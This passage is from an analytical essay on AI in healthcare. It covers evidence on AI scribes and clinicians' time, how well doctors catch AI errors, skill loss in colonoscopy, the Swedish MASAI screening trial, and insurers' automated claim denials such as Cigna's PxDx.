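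*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago study, found a saving close to the one in the example. Its 125 volunteers spent 1.8 fewer minutes per appointment on notes than comparable colleagues. Neither the number of visits nor the length of appointments changed. Patients may still have received some of the saved time. The average appointment in these data lasted about an hour and a half, presumably because the clock started at check-in, so two more minutes with the doctor would hardly have shown up.

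Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. Each week, doctors with a scribe saw 0.80 more patients and billed for 1.81 more relative value units, which American payers use to price a doctor's work. At Medicare's rates this comes to $3,044 a year for each doctor. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate about $2,000, but the two results aren't independent, because San Francisco was one of the five sites in their larger study. Both sums are far below the $44,000 that the imaginary clinic could earn by turning all of its saved time into visits.

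Doctors who choose a scribe may differ from those who decline one, so randomised trials give a better estimate of the time saved. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers in Los Angeles assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. Doctors using Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits.

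The effect was larger in a smaller trial in Wisconsin. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians to receive a scribe in one of three waves. With the scribe, clinicians spent about 20 fewer minutes on notes per eight-hour day. They also seemed to work less outside office hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed some outliers.

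Clinicians seem to feel better with a scribe than the minutes saved would suggest. In Los Angeles, burnout and workload scores improved even with the scribe that saved no significant time, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, and professional fulfilment rose, though not significantly, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

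In another widely cited study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. The clinicians were all volunteers, and the study had no comparison group. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the certainty of the evidence on scribes as limited, partly because two commercial products dominate the evidence.

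Few researchers have measured how patients benefit from a scribe. The 263 clinicians reported that they gave patients more focused attention, but they were rating their own behavior. The Wisconsin team interviewed 20 patients, who said their clinicians were more present and engaged, explained things more clearly, and asked more open-ended questions. The team had invited 856 patients, so these 20 may not be typical.

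This evidence is thin, but it is the best evidence for Topol's hope, and it doesn't depend on saving time. A doctor who has stopped typing can look at her patient for the whole visit, even if the visit is no longer than before. Sparrow and Hatherley argue mainly about time and give this possibility too little weight. But the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, warns in *AI in Healthcare* that clinicians who rely on AI for their notes may become worse at observing and listening.

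### Where the time went

None of these studies measured how clinicians used the time they saved, though Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that they spent some of it checking notes, answering patients' messages and reviewing records.

If a visit takes half an hour, an extra half a visit a week takes about 15 minutes. A clinician with two eight-hour clinic days a week saves about 27 minutes a week in the electronic record, and one with five such days saves about 67. By this rough estimate, extra visits would take up between a fifth and just over half of the time saved. The rest could have gone to longer conversations, other paperwork or finishing work earlier.

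In a primary care simulation reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, note-writing took up 36.3% of the encounter without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one, yet the encounters were not significantly shorter. The clinicians may have talked more. They also had to review and edit the drafts, and no real patients were waiting to be seen.

In an editorial accompanying the five-site study, researchers at the insurer Kaiser Permanente complained that the evidence reflects what is easiest to measure, such as documentation minutes and billing. According to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, they also warned that health systems would waste the benefit if they relied on extra visits to pay for the scribes. Sparrow and Hatherley had predicted that hospitals would focus too much on what they can measure,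 and researchers have so far done much the same.

These studies give only slight support to the prediction that saved time will go to seeing more patients. Visits rose a little in San Francisco and across the five sites, but not in Chicago. Clinicians quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said that AI hadn't made it easier to see more patients. But the studies are a weak test, because Sparrow and Hatherley were predicting what managers would do, and these employers weren't trying to increase visits. None of the five institutions required clinicians to book additional patients in return for a scribe, and San Francisco set no new productivity targets. The estimates of Rotenstein and colleagues are also most reliable only for the first five months after adoption.

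Managers may also have financial reasons to let doctors keep the time saved. Exhausted doctors resign, and replacing them is expensive. At the American health system Providence, a controlled trial found that clinicians spent 2.5 fewer hours a week on after-hours documentation. An executive there said, "We didn't roll this out as a productivity thing" (quoted in TechTarget's *Providence Health's ACI test shows burnout improvements*). Managers who think this way may let a doctor keep her 32 minutes. The rest is good for her and probably for her patients, but Topol promised patients more conversation with their doctors.

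British doctors and managers appear to want different things from AI scribes. In *Digital morphine*, Segal, Allen and colleagues (2026) write that clinicians adopted scribes to survive the day, while many boards hope to get more patients through. They doubt that the boards will succeed, because a British general practitioner often handles two or three problems in a slot of 10 to 15 minutes, and the few minutes a scribe saves only keep her work from running into the evening. Their claim that scribes do not increase the number of patients seen is slightly too strong, since the American cohorts did show a small rise, but their explanation of why the rise is small is convincing.

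Hospitals have also saved money without adding visits, by replacing human scribes with AI. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of Wisconsin clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million, and that the health system counted scribe savings towards a $2 million budget reduction.

Hospitals can also recover the cost of AI scribes through billing. *Policy brief* describes what it calls a coding arms race, in which companies now sell scribes on the revenue from more intensive coding, meaning notes that justify a higher charge for the same visit. This might protect the length of visits, since a hospital that covers the cost this way has less need to shorten them. Insurers and taxpayers would then pay for the scribes, whether or not patients received more care.

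### Whether a duty lapses when people will not comply

If managers eventually fill every minute saved by AI note-taking with more visits, someone might conclude that the duty to give patients time was never realistic, and so was never a duty. This assumes that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do.

The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) that this principle, even if true, does not excuse people who are merely unwilling. On his account, a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. A manager who could lengthen appointments by changing a schedule, but sincerely says he will never bring himself to do it, is able but unwilling, so the duty still binds him. His reluctance does not become an excuse when every other manager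 shares it.

Some people who fail to give patients time, however, would plausibly count as unable to by Estlund's test. The doctor with 16 appointments usually can't lengthen them, because somebody else books them and the next patient has already arrived. A small clinic that lengthens its visits while its rivals do not may try hard and still go bankrupt. But the hospital, the insurer or the legislature could change the schedule or the method of payment, so it makes sense to look for the duty there. Much of the economic objection's force comes from addressing the demand to the doctor, who has the least power to meet it.

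Many cases fall between those where people are plainly able to do something and those where they are plainly unable. *Political Feasibility* (2012), by Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, distinguishes two kinds of constraint that help in thinking about these cases. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as economic arrangements, institutions and culture, only make it less likely, and people can change them over time. Where there are only soft constraints, feasibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how likely the people concerned are to succeed if they try, so mere reluctance to try does not make an outcome infeasible.

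The feasibility of longer visits depends partly on how clinics are paid, which a legislature can change. Longer visits are more feasible in a clinic with a capped patient list than in one that depends on payment per visit. Sparrow and Hatherley argue that AI could weaken the medical profession. If it demoralises and divides doctors, their attempts to win more time will fail more often, and longer visits will become less feasible with every year of delay. This is a reason to start campaigning early, and Sparrow and Hatherley note that people who worry about care in medicine need not wait for AI before they campaign for it.

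Expected non-compliance affects what people should do next. In a well-known example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), a journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and could finish on time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. He ought to accept and write the review, but since he won't write it, many people think he ought to decline so that somebody else can.

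A lawmaker who expects hospitals to give doctors five seconds per approval faces a similar choice. The best outcome is a law that requires review and enough time for doctors to do it. If hospitals will never provide that time, the law may only make doctors take the blame for mistakes, without making patients safer. A cruder rule that an inspector can check might then work better, such as a minimum appointment length or a limit on approvals per hour.

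If the economic objection is right, a role reserved for humans needs institutions to support it, and without them some ways of writing the reservation do more harm than good. But the objection is a prediction about what managers will do, so it does not weaken the arguments for human care or show that reserving the role is a mistake.

An argument about scarcity could show that, at least for some patients. If longer visits for sixteen people mean that two others see no doctor, those two also have a claim to care, and a clinic that shortens visits to see them is not neglecting its duty. This would be true even if no manager cared about profit. A hospital that wants shorter visits to improve its margins will also cite the waiting list, so it matters whether the extra appointments go to people who were waiting.

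Segal and colleagues would like the time saved by AI scribes to go to longer consultations for patients with several serious conditions. In many clinics this would require little more than a change to the booking system. The five American institutions did not ask clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, but a manager could reverse that in next year's schedule unless a contract, payment rule or law prevented it.

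## Clinicians who check AI: what the experiments show

Even if a contract or law protects a doctor's time and she uses it to check every proposal the software makes, her checking makes patients safer only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. There may be other reasons to keep her, such as her relationship with the patient or the need for someone to be accountable. But hospitals and regulators usually defend the check as a safety measure, and researchers have tested it as one.

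### When a check helps

Call the AI's error rate e. Let c be the share of its errors that the doctor catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Her check removes e·c errors and adds (1 − e)·f new ones, so it improves accuracy only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a clinician catches 80% of the software's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs. If the software misreads 5% of 10,000 scans, it makes 500 errors, of which she catches 400 and misses 100. She also overrides 95 of the 9,500 correct readings. That leaves 195 errors, or 1.95%, well below the software's 5%.

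If a new version misreads only 0.5% of the scans, it makes 50 errors and the doctor catches 40, but she also overrides about 100 of the 9,950 correct readings. The total is about 110 errors, or 1.1%, more than twice as many as if nobody had checked. She is as careful as before, but she now has few errors to catch and thousands of correct readings she might wrongly override. With these values of c and f, the check stops helping once the software's error rate falls below about 1.2%.

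Some errors are more serious than others, but the formula counts them all equally. Missing a bleed in the brain can kill a patient, while a false alarm may only lead to a second scan. In the second example, the doctor prevents 40 errors and introduces about 100, so her check is still worth having if the errors she prevents are, on average, more than two and a half times as serious as those she causes. The values of c and f also depend on the doctor's experience, how much she trusts the software, and what kind of mistake it makes, though the formula treats them as fixed.

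### Misleading suggestions

A 2023 experiment shows how far trust in a machine can lower c. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

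When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right on 19.8% of images, the moderately experienced on 24.8% and the very experienced on 45.5%.

These figures give rough values for c and f. The very experienced radiologists caught about 45% of the wrong suggestions and departed from about 18% of the correct ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, they would misrate about 29% of images, compared with 30% if they accepted every suggestion. The least experienced would misrate about 38%, so their checking would add errors even with an AI that is wrong this often. The calculation is a little unfair to the radiologists, because they often differ by one step on the scale, which may not change what happens to the patient.

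The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A hospital would also probably not keep a real product that was wrong on three images in ten. The figures do not show how well the same radiologists would have rated the 12 images without AI suggestions.

A newer experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham used a commercial product and did include unaided reading. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI, then with it six weeks later. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recognised) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at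 these images slightly less closely with AI.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, compared with 21% when they read unaided. The product attaches a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged one normal mammogram when they read it without AI. The AI marked three areas on it, none with a score above 35%, and only two readers flagged it when they had the AI's marks.

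A doctor can examine a mark and dismiss it, but when the software misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts her to look again. Chen's team therefore suggests that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers, even if this means accepting some false alarms. They add that the number of marks shouldn't rise, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. This was a pilot study in which the AI was wrong on almost half the cases, so the effects could be quite different in size in a real clinic.

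### AI alone and doctors with AI

The problem extends well beyond radiology. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. A hospital that wanted only accuracy would therefore often have done better to use one or the other alone.

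The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single research project. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People identified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They correctly judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

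Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. In the formula, such people have a high c and a low f. If this is right, a doctor's check becomes less useful as the software becomes better at the task than she is, and the falling error rate in the earlier example is only part of the reason.

Explaining the AI's output or stating its confidence made no significant difference across these experiments. The explainability that Omeljančiuk and colleagues demand may still help a doctor answer to her patient, but this evidence gives little reason to expect it to make her more accurate.

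The meta-analysis covers AI systems older than today's. Many of its participants were students or online workers, and it includes only arrangements that researchers chose to study. In nearly all of these arrangements, a person received the AI's complete answer and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their results were slightly better, but the gain was not statistically significant.

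Studies of doctors using large language models have found similar but less consistent results. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compare a newer model with results from two earlier experiments. In one of those experiments, 50 general physicians worked through six written diagnostic cases. Access to GPT-4 barely improved their scores, although GPT-4 did much better alone. The median score was 74% for doctors with conventional resources, 76% for doctors who could also use GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

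Inexperience may explain part of this. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative AI system. The other earlier experiment, on five cases about managing a patient's treatment, had a different result. Doctors scored 34% without GPT-4 and 41% with it, nearly matching the 42% that GPT-4 scored alone.

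The newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 86% on the management cases and 97% on the diagnostic ones. Its lead over doctors with GPT-4 was large and statistically significant on the management cases, but not on the diagnostic ones. None of the doctors had o1-preview, so neither comparison shows how well they could have done with it.

A version of this research, published in *Science* in 2026, drew wide attention for its results in a Boston emergency department. A related model, o1, gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing which came from the AI. The published study covered 76 cases (Narang, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026). The AI's lead was widest when patients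 first arrived and the least information was available.

The physicians in the emergency comparison worked without AI, so the comparison is evidence about whether the physicians or the model were more accurate alone. It does not show that a doctor reviewing the model's answers would have made them worse. Together with the meta-analysis, it gives some reason to expect that, but an experiment would have to test it.

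The model also worked from text that staff had written in the patients' records after seeing and questioning the patients. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang that models are not good at gathering information from many sources, as a doctor does when she examines a patient, hears hesitation in his voice or phones a colleague. Another of the researchers, Peter Brodeur, warned in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could name the right disease and also recommend needless tests that might harm the patient. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models, which may have widened the lead on diagnosis from records, but greater strength does not by itself enable a model to examine patients.

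Rodman thinks the most obvious use for such a model is to spot when a doctor may be going wrong. The AI then checks the doctor, which reverses the usual arrangement. The doctor forms her own view first, so the AI's answer can't anchor it, and she keeps practising diagnosis. She must still decide what to do when the AI disagrees, and the formula applies to that decision too.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

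Working with AI may also weaken the skill doctors need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for detecting adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes the study's design and weaknesses.

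The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the tool was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

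The study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. The later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate, but the rate fell. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, and Zhou points out that this time can greatly affect how many adenomas they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, though not significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

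A later study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, found no such decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), doctors who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients got better at unaided examinations after working with the AI, while doctors with lower detection rates neither improved nor declined. Okumura's study had a longer follow-up than the earlier one, but it came from a single centre, and its research team included developers of the AI system. Together, the two studies leave unclear whether AI deskills experienced doctors. Neither looked at trainees who might learn with the tool from the start and never acquire the unaided skill.

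Patients may still be better off overall with AI. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Any loss of skill would matter when the tool is unavailable or misses an adenoma that only the doctor could notice. If the doctor in the first example went from catching 80% of errors to 40%, her check would stop helping once the software's error rate fell below about 2.4%, twice the earlier threshold.

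### The Swedish screening trial

The most hopeful evidence comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is expensive and hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. MASAI used AI to help decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

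*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the images at each level. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. They had to recall any woman in the highest 1% of risk for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could do the single readings.

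With AI-supported screening, radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings, 61,248 compared with 109,692 in the comparison group, according to EMJ's *AI Boosts Cancer Detection in Swedish Mammography Trial*. The news site ecancer reported that AI-supported screening found more cancers without raising the rate of false positives. In the early safety analysis of about 80,000 women, screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the comparison group.

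Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some of those cancers might never have harmed the woman. The final results therefore focused on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

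The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish the reduction that ecancer reports. It does show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, the limit the researchers had set in advance. That is an impressive result given that the number of readings fell by almost half.

MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the single reader added on the images with lower scores. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening detected had a score of 10. If the same held in the safety analysis, the single readers found roughly 24 to 32 cancers in about 36,000 mammograms, or one for every 1,100 to 1,500 readings. A screening programme short of money might well consider dropping those readings next, although they found cancers in women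 whom the software had placed outside the highest-risk group.

The trial also had favourable conditions, since all the readings took place at one experienced unit, with one kind of mammography machine and one AI product. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, said in a news release quoted by AJMC (2026) that the time saved could let radiologists do other clinical work and might shorten patients' waits. As with AI scribes, this depends on how managers use the time.

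### The case against relying on the clinician

MASAI's radiologists had a narrow task and a procedure that researchers had designed carefully. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues think many clinicians have neither. In a Viewpoint published in The Lancet in June 2026, they argue that a human in the loop offers "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Pakenham-Walsh (2026) gives their summary and some extracts.

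They offer three reasons. Clinicians work under constraints, including time pressure, that keep them from seriously questioning an output. AI can also spread existing inequities in health care further than any single biased doctor could. Finally, some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and a lone reviewer who is assumed to be neutral is poorly placed to notice them. For example, software might miss heart disease mainly in older women from one ethnic minority. A doctor who sees two such patients a month could not detect the pattern, however carefully she checked each case.

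Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI output as one opinion in a joint deliberation, that communities control a form of governance with authority to suspend harmful systems, and that liability shift from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Abulibdeh and colleagues say clinicians lack time, and the first proposal would take more of it. The third is more promising, because a hospital that pays for the software's errors has a financial reason to find them. The paper's general criticism fits the experiments on misleading suggestions well, but it fits MASAI less well because radiologists there were doing much of the detection themselves.

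The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price identifies a similar problem but proposes a different solution. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he accepts that regulators or national laboratories can handle some governance of medical AI centrally, and that the hospitals using it must handle some locally. But a large part falls to individual clinicians, and research suggests that they are badly prepared for it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, his reasons include rushed work, automation bias and many clinicians' lack of training in AI.

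In the short term, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians limited, clearly defined oversight roles, with training and continued monitoring. In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI systems on the assumption that clinicians will supervise them very little. Experts would audit random samples of the systems' work after release. A system that passed such tests could serve places with few doctors, where a rule requiring constant review might leave patients without care.

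One of Price's examples suggests that central testing would be hard. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A national laboratory could miss such a fault unless it tested the system in many places. Small hospitals could catch it locally, but they often lack the staff, and Price acknowledges that they then rely on their clinicians.

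His argument is strongest for questions of fact, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. A regulator could adopt his tests for these questions and still require clinicians to talk with patients about which treatment they want.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors may also hesitate to override AI because of the possible consequences for themselves. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a thyroid scan to be harmless, while the AI flags it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she must document and justify her decision and reassure the patient. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient will have come to harm, and the record will show that the doctor dismissed a warning.

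A doctor checking an AI's flags takes a greater risk by wrongly dismissing one than by wrongly following one. A patient whose cancer she dismissed has an obvious reason to sue, whereas a patient who has a needless biopsy will probably feel relieved by the result, and the doctor can point to the AI's flag. Negligence generally depends on whether a doctor acted as a competent colleague would have, so her position may get worse as more of her colleagues follow the software. It is still unsettled how courts will treat such cases, and she could also be held liable for accepting a recommendation she should have recognised as wrong.

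Fear of liability would tend to reduce both justified and unjustified overrides. Suppose it halves both, so that the doctor catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the total error rate rises from 1.95% to about 3.5%. If the software is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the total falls from 1.1% to 0.8% because she interferes less, but it would be lower still, at 0.5%, if she didn't review the outputs at all.

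Thomas Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society, that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. This is compatible with the worry about liability if doctors must be ready to explain why they agreed with the AI as well as why they overrode it. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to briefly justify their decisions in a random sample of cases, including those in which they accepted the AI's output.

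### Checks that are worth paying for

The formula supports reviewing only some cases. Suppose the software in the earlier example, which misreads 50 of 10,000 scans, can flag its 1,000 least certain readings, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. If the doctor reviews only those, at her usual rates she catches 32 errors, misses 8 and wrongly overrides about 10 correct readings. The 10 errors in the scans she doesn't review bring the total to about 28, compared with 50 if nobody checks and 110 if she checks every scan.

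These numbers are also invented. The method works only if the software's uncertainty reliably predicts its mistakes. If the software gave wrong results with high certainty for one group of patients, the doctor would not review their scans. Somebody therefore has to audit a random sample of the scans not sent to the doctor, much as Price proposes.

Selecting cases can also give doctors enough time to review each one properly. Reading 1,000 scans for five minutes each takes the same time as reading 10,000 for 30 seconds each. But a manager who wants to save money could keep the 30 seconds per scan and cut the doctor's hours by nine-tenths. Some health insurers have reportedly let their doctors approve decisions within seconds. A rule that selects cases for review therefore also needs to limit the number of cases per hour. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the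 loop* includes time to assess the output among its conditions for effective human judgement.

Hospitals can also measure c and f for their own reviewers. Ordinary work gives too little information, because a doctor who reviews 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 0.5% will see only about five errors. Hospitals can plant more. In an experiment reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) altered the AI results for 12 of 90 chest X-rays. A hospital could plant errors in the AI results for old images whose correct diagnosis it knows, without putting patients at risk. It would need a fair number of them, since even with 50 it could measure a catch rate of 80% only to within about 11 percentage points.

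Zhou's unit at Stanford already tracks how often each doctor finds adenomas and helps those with low rates to improve. Tracking the same rate in examinations done without AI would show whether doctors were losing skill, provided that they still did enough of these examinations.

Radiologists in MASAI got that practice as a side effect of the trial's design. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read images with AI, so they read unaided in about half their sessions. A screening programme that adopts AI for every woman will lose this practice unless it schedules sessions without AI, and those sessions will reduce the number of readings that AI saves.

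## Insurance denials and the doctor's signature

American health insurers have less reason than hospitals to want their doctors to catch a computer's mistakes. When a hospital's AI misses a cancer on a scan, the mistake harms the hospital's own patient and may lead to a lawsuit, whereas each wrongful denial that an insurer's doctor corrects costs the insurer money. Insurers' doctors have also been signing off on computers' decisions for more than a decade, so there is a longer record of what happens to the human role.

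### Why a doctor has to sign

Insurers decide whether care is medically necessary at two points. In prior authorisation, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. In claims review, the insurer decides after treatment whether to pay the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis of a state bill on AI in insurance, explains that insurers use prior authorisation to avoid paying for unnecessary care, which helps keep premiums down. Prior authorisation can also delay treatment or lead patients to give up on it.

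In 2024 insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions just in Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their government-funded benefits. The count comes from the research group KFF, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cites it in a lawsuit (EFF, 2026).

An insurer that calls a treatment unnecessary contradicts the doctor who examined the patient. Many states therefore require one of the insurer's own doctors to review the case before a denial on medical grounds. Regulators expect that doctor to read the patient's records and use medical judgement. Approvals usually don't need this review. In California, an insurer's ordinary staff can approve a request, but only a competent clinician can deny it.

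### PxDx

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, handled this requirement. Cigna had a list showing the diagnoses for which it would pay for particular tests and procedures. A program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared claims with the list. If the diagnosis on a claim didn't match the procedure, the program marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employed to review claims. According to former employees, medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

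PxDx was a simple matching program, and a clerk with a printed table could have done the same work more slowly. A doctor's review can therefore become a formality even when the software isn't sophisticated AI and the doctor isn't in awe of it.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which is about 40 hours' work at the average speed. At five minutes each, those claims would have taken one person about five years.

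Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to question them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If the executives' estimate is right, ordinary review of these claims would have cost more than the denials saved. The review requirement had protected patients partly because it was expensive to meet, and Cigna added the test to the list once it had a cheap way to comply.

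Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed one after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

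Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. That is a fair distinction, though a patient who gets an unexpected bill may well refuse the next test.

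Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, said that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors who rubber-stamped the program's output would have difficulty complying with state law. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description, not making a finding against Cigna. HealthLeaders reported that two Cigna members in California filed a class action in 2023, alleging that PxDx let the company bypass the individual review that the law required.

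### nH Predict

Doctors using PxDx lacked the information they needed to disagree with it. Staff using UnitedHealth's nH Predict may have had enough information to disagree with that tool, but the plaintiffs in the lawsuit over it allege that staff were not free to act on what they knew.

nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and gives a target discharge date, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle in a fall at the age of 91 and whose doctor recommended physical therapy. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth relied on the tool to stop paying for such care too early. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate and that the company knows this. If that figure comes from appeals, it may not apply to other denials, because patients are more likely to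 appeal decisions that look wrong.

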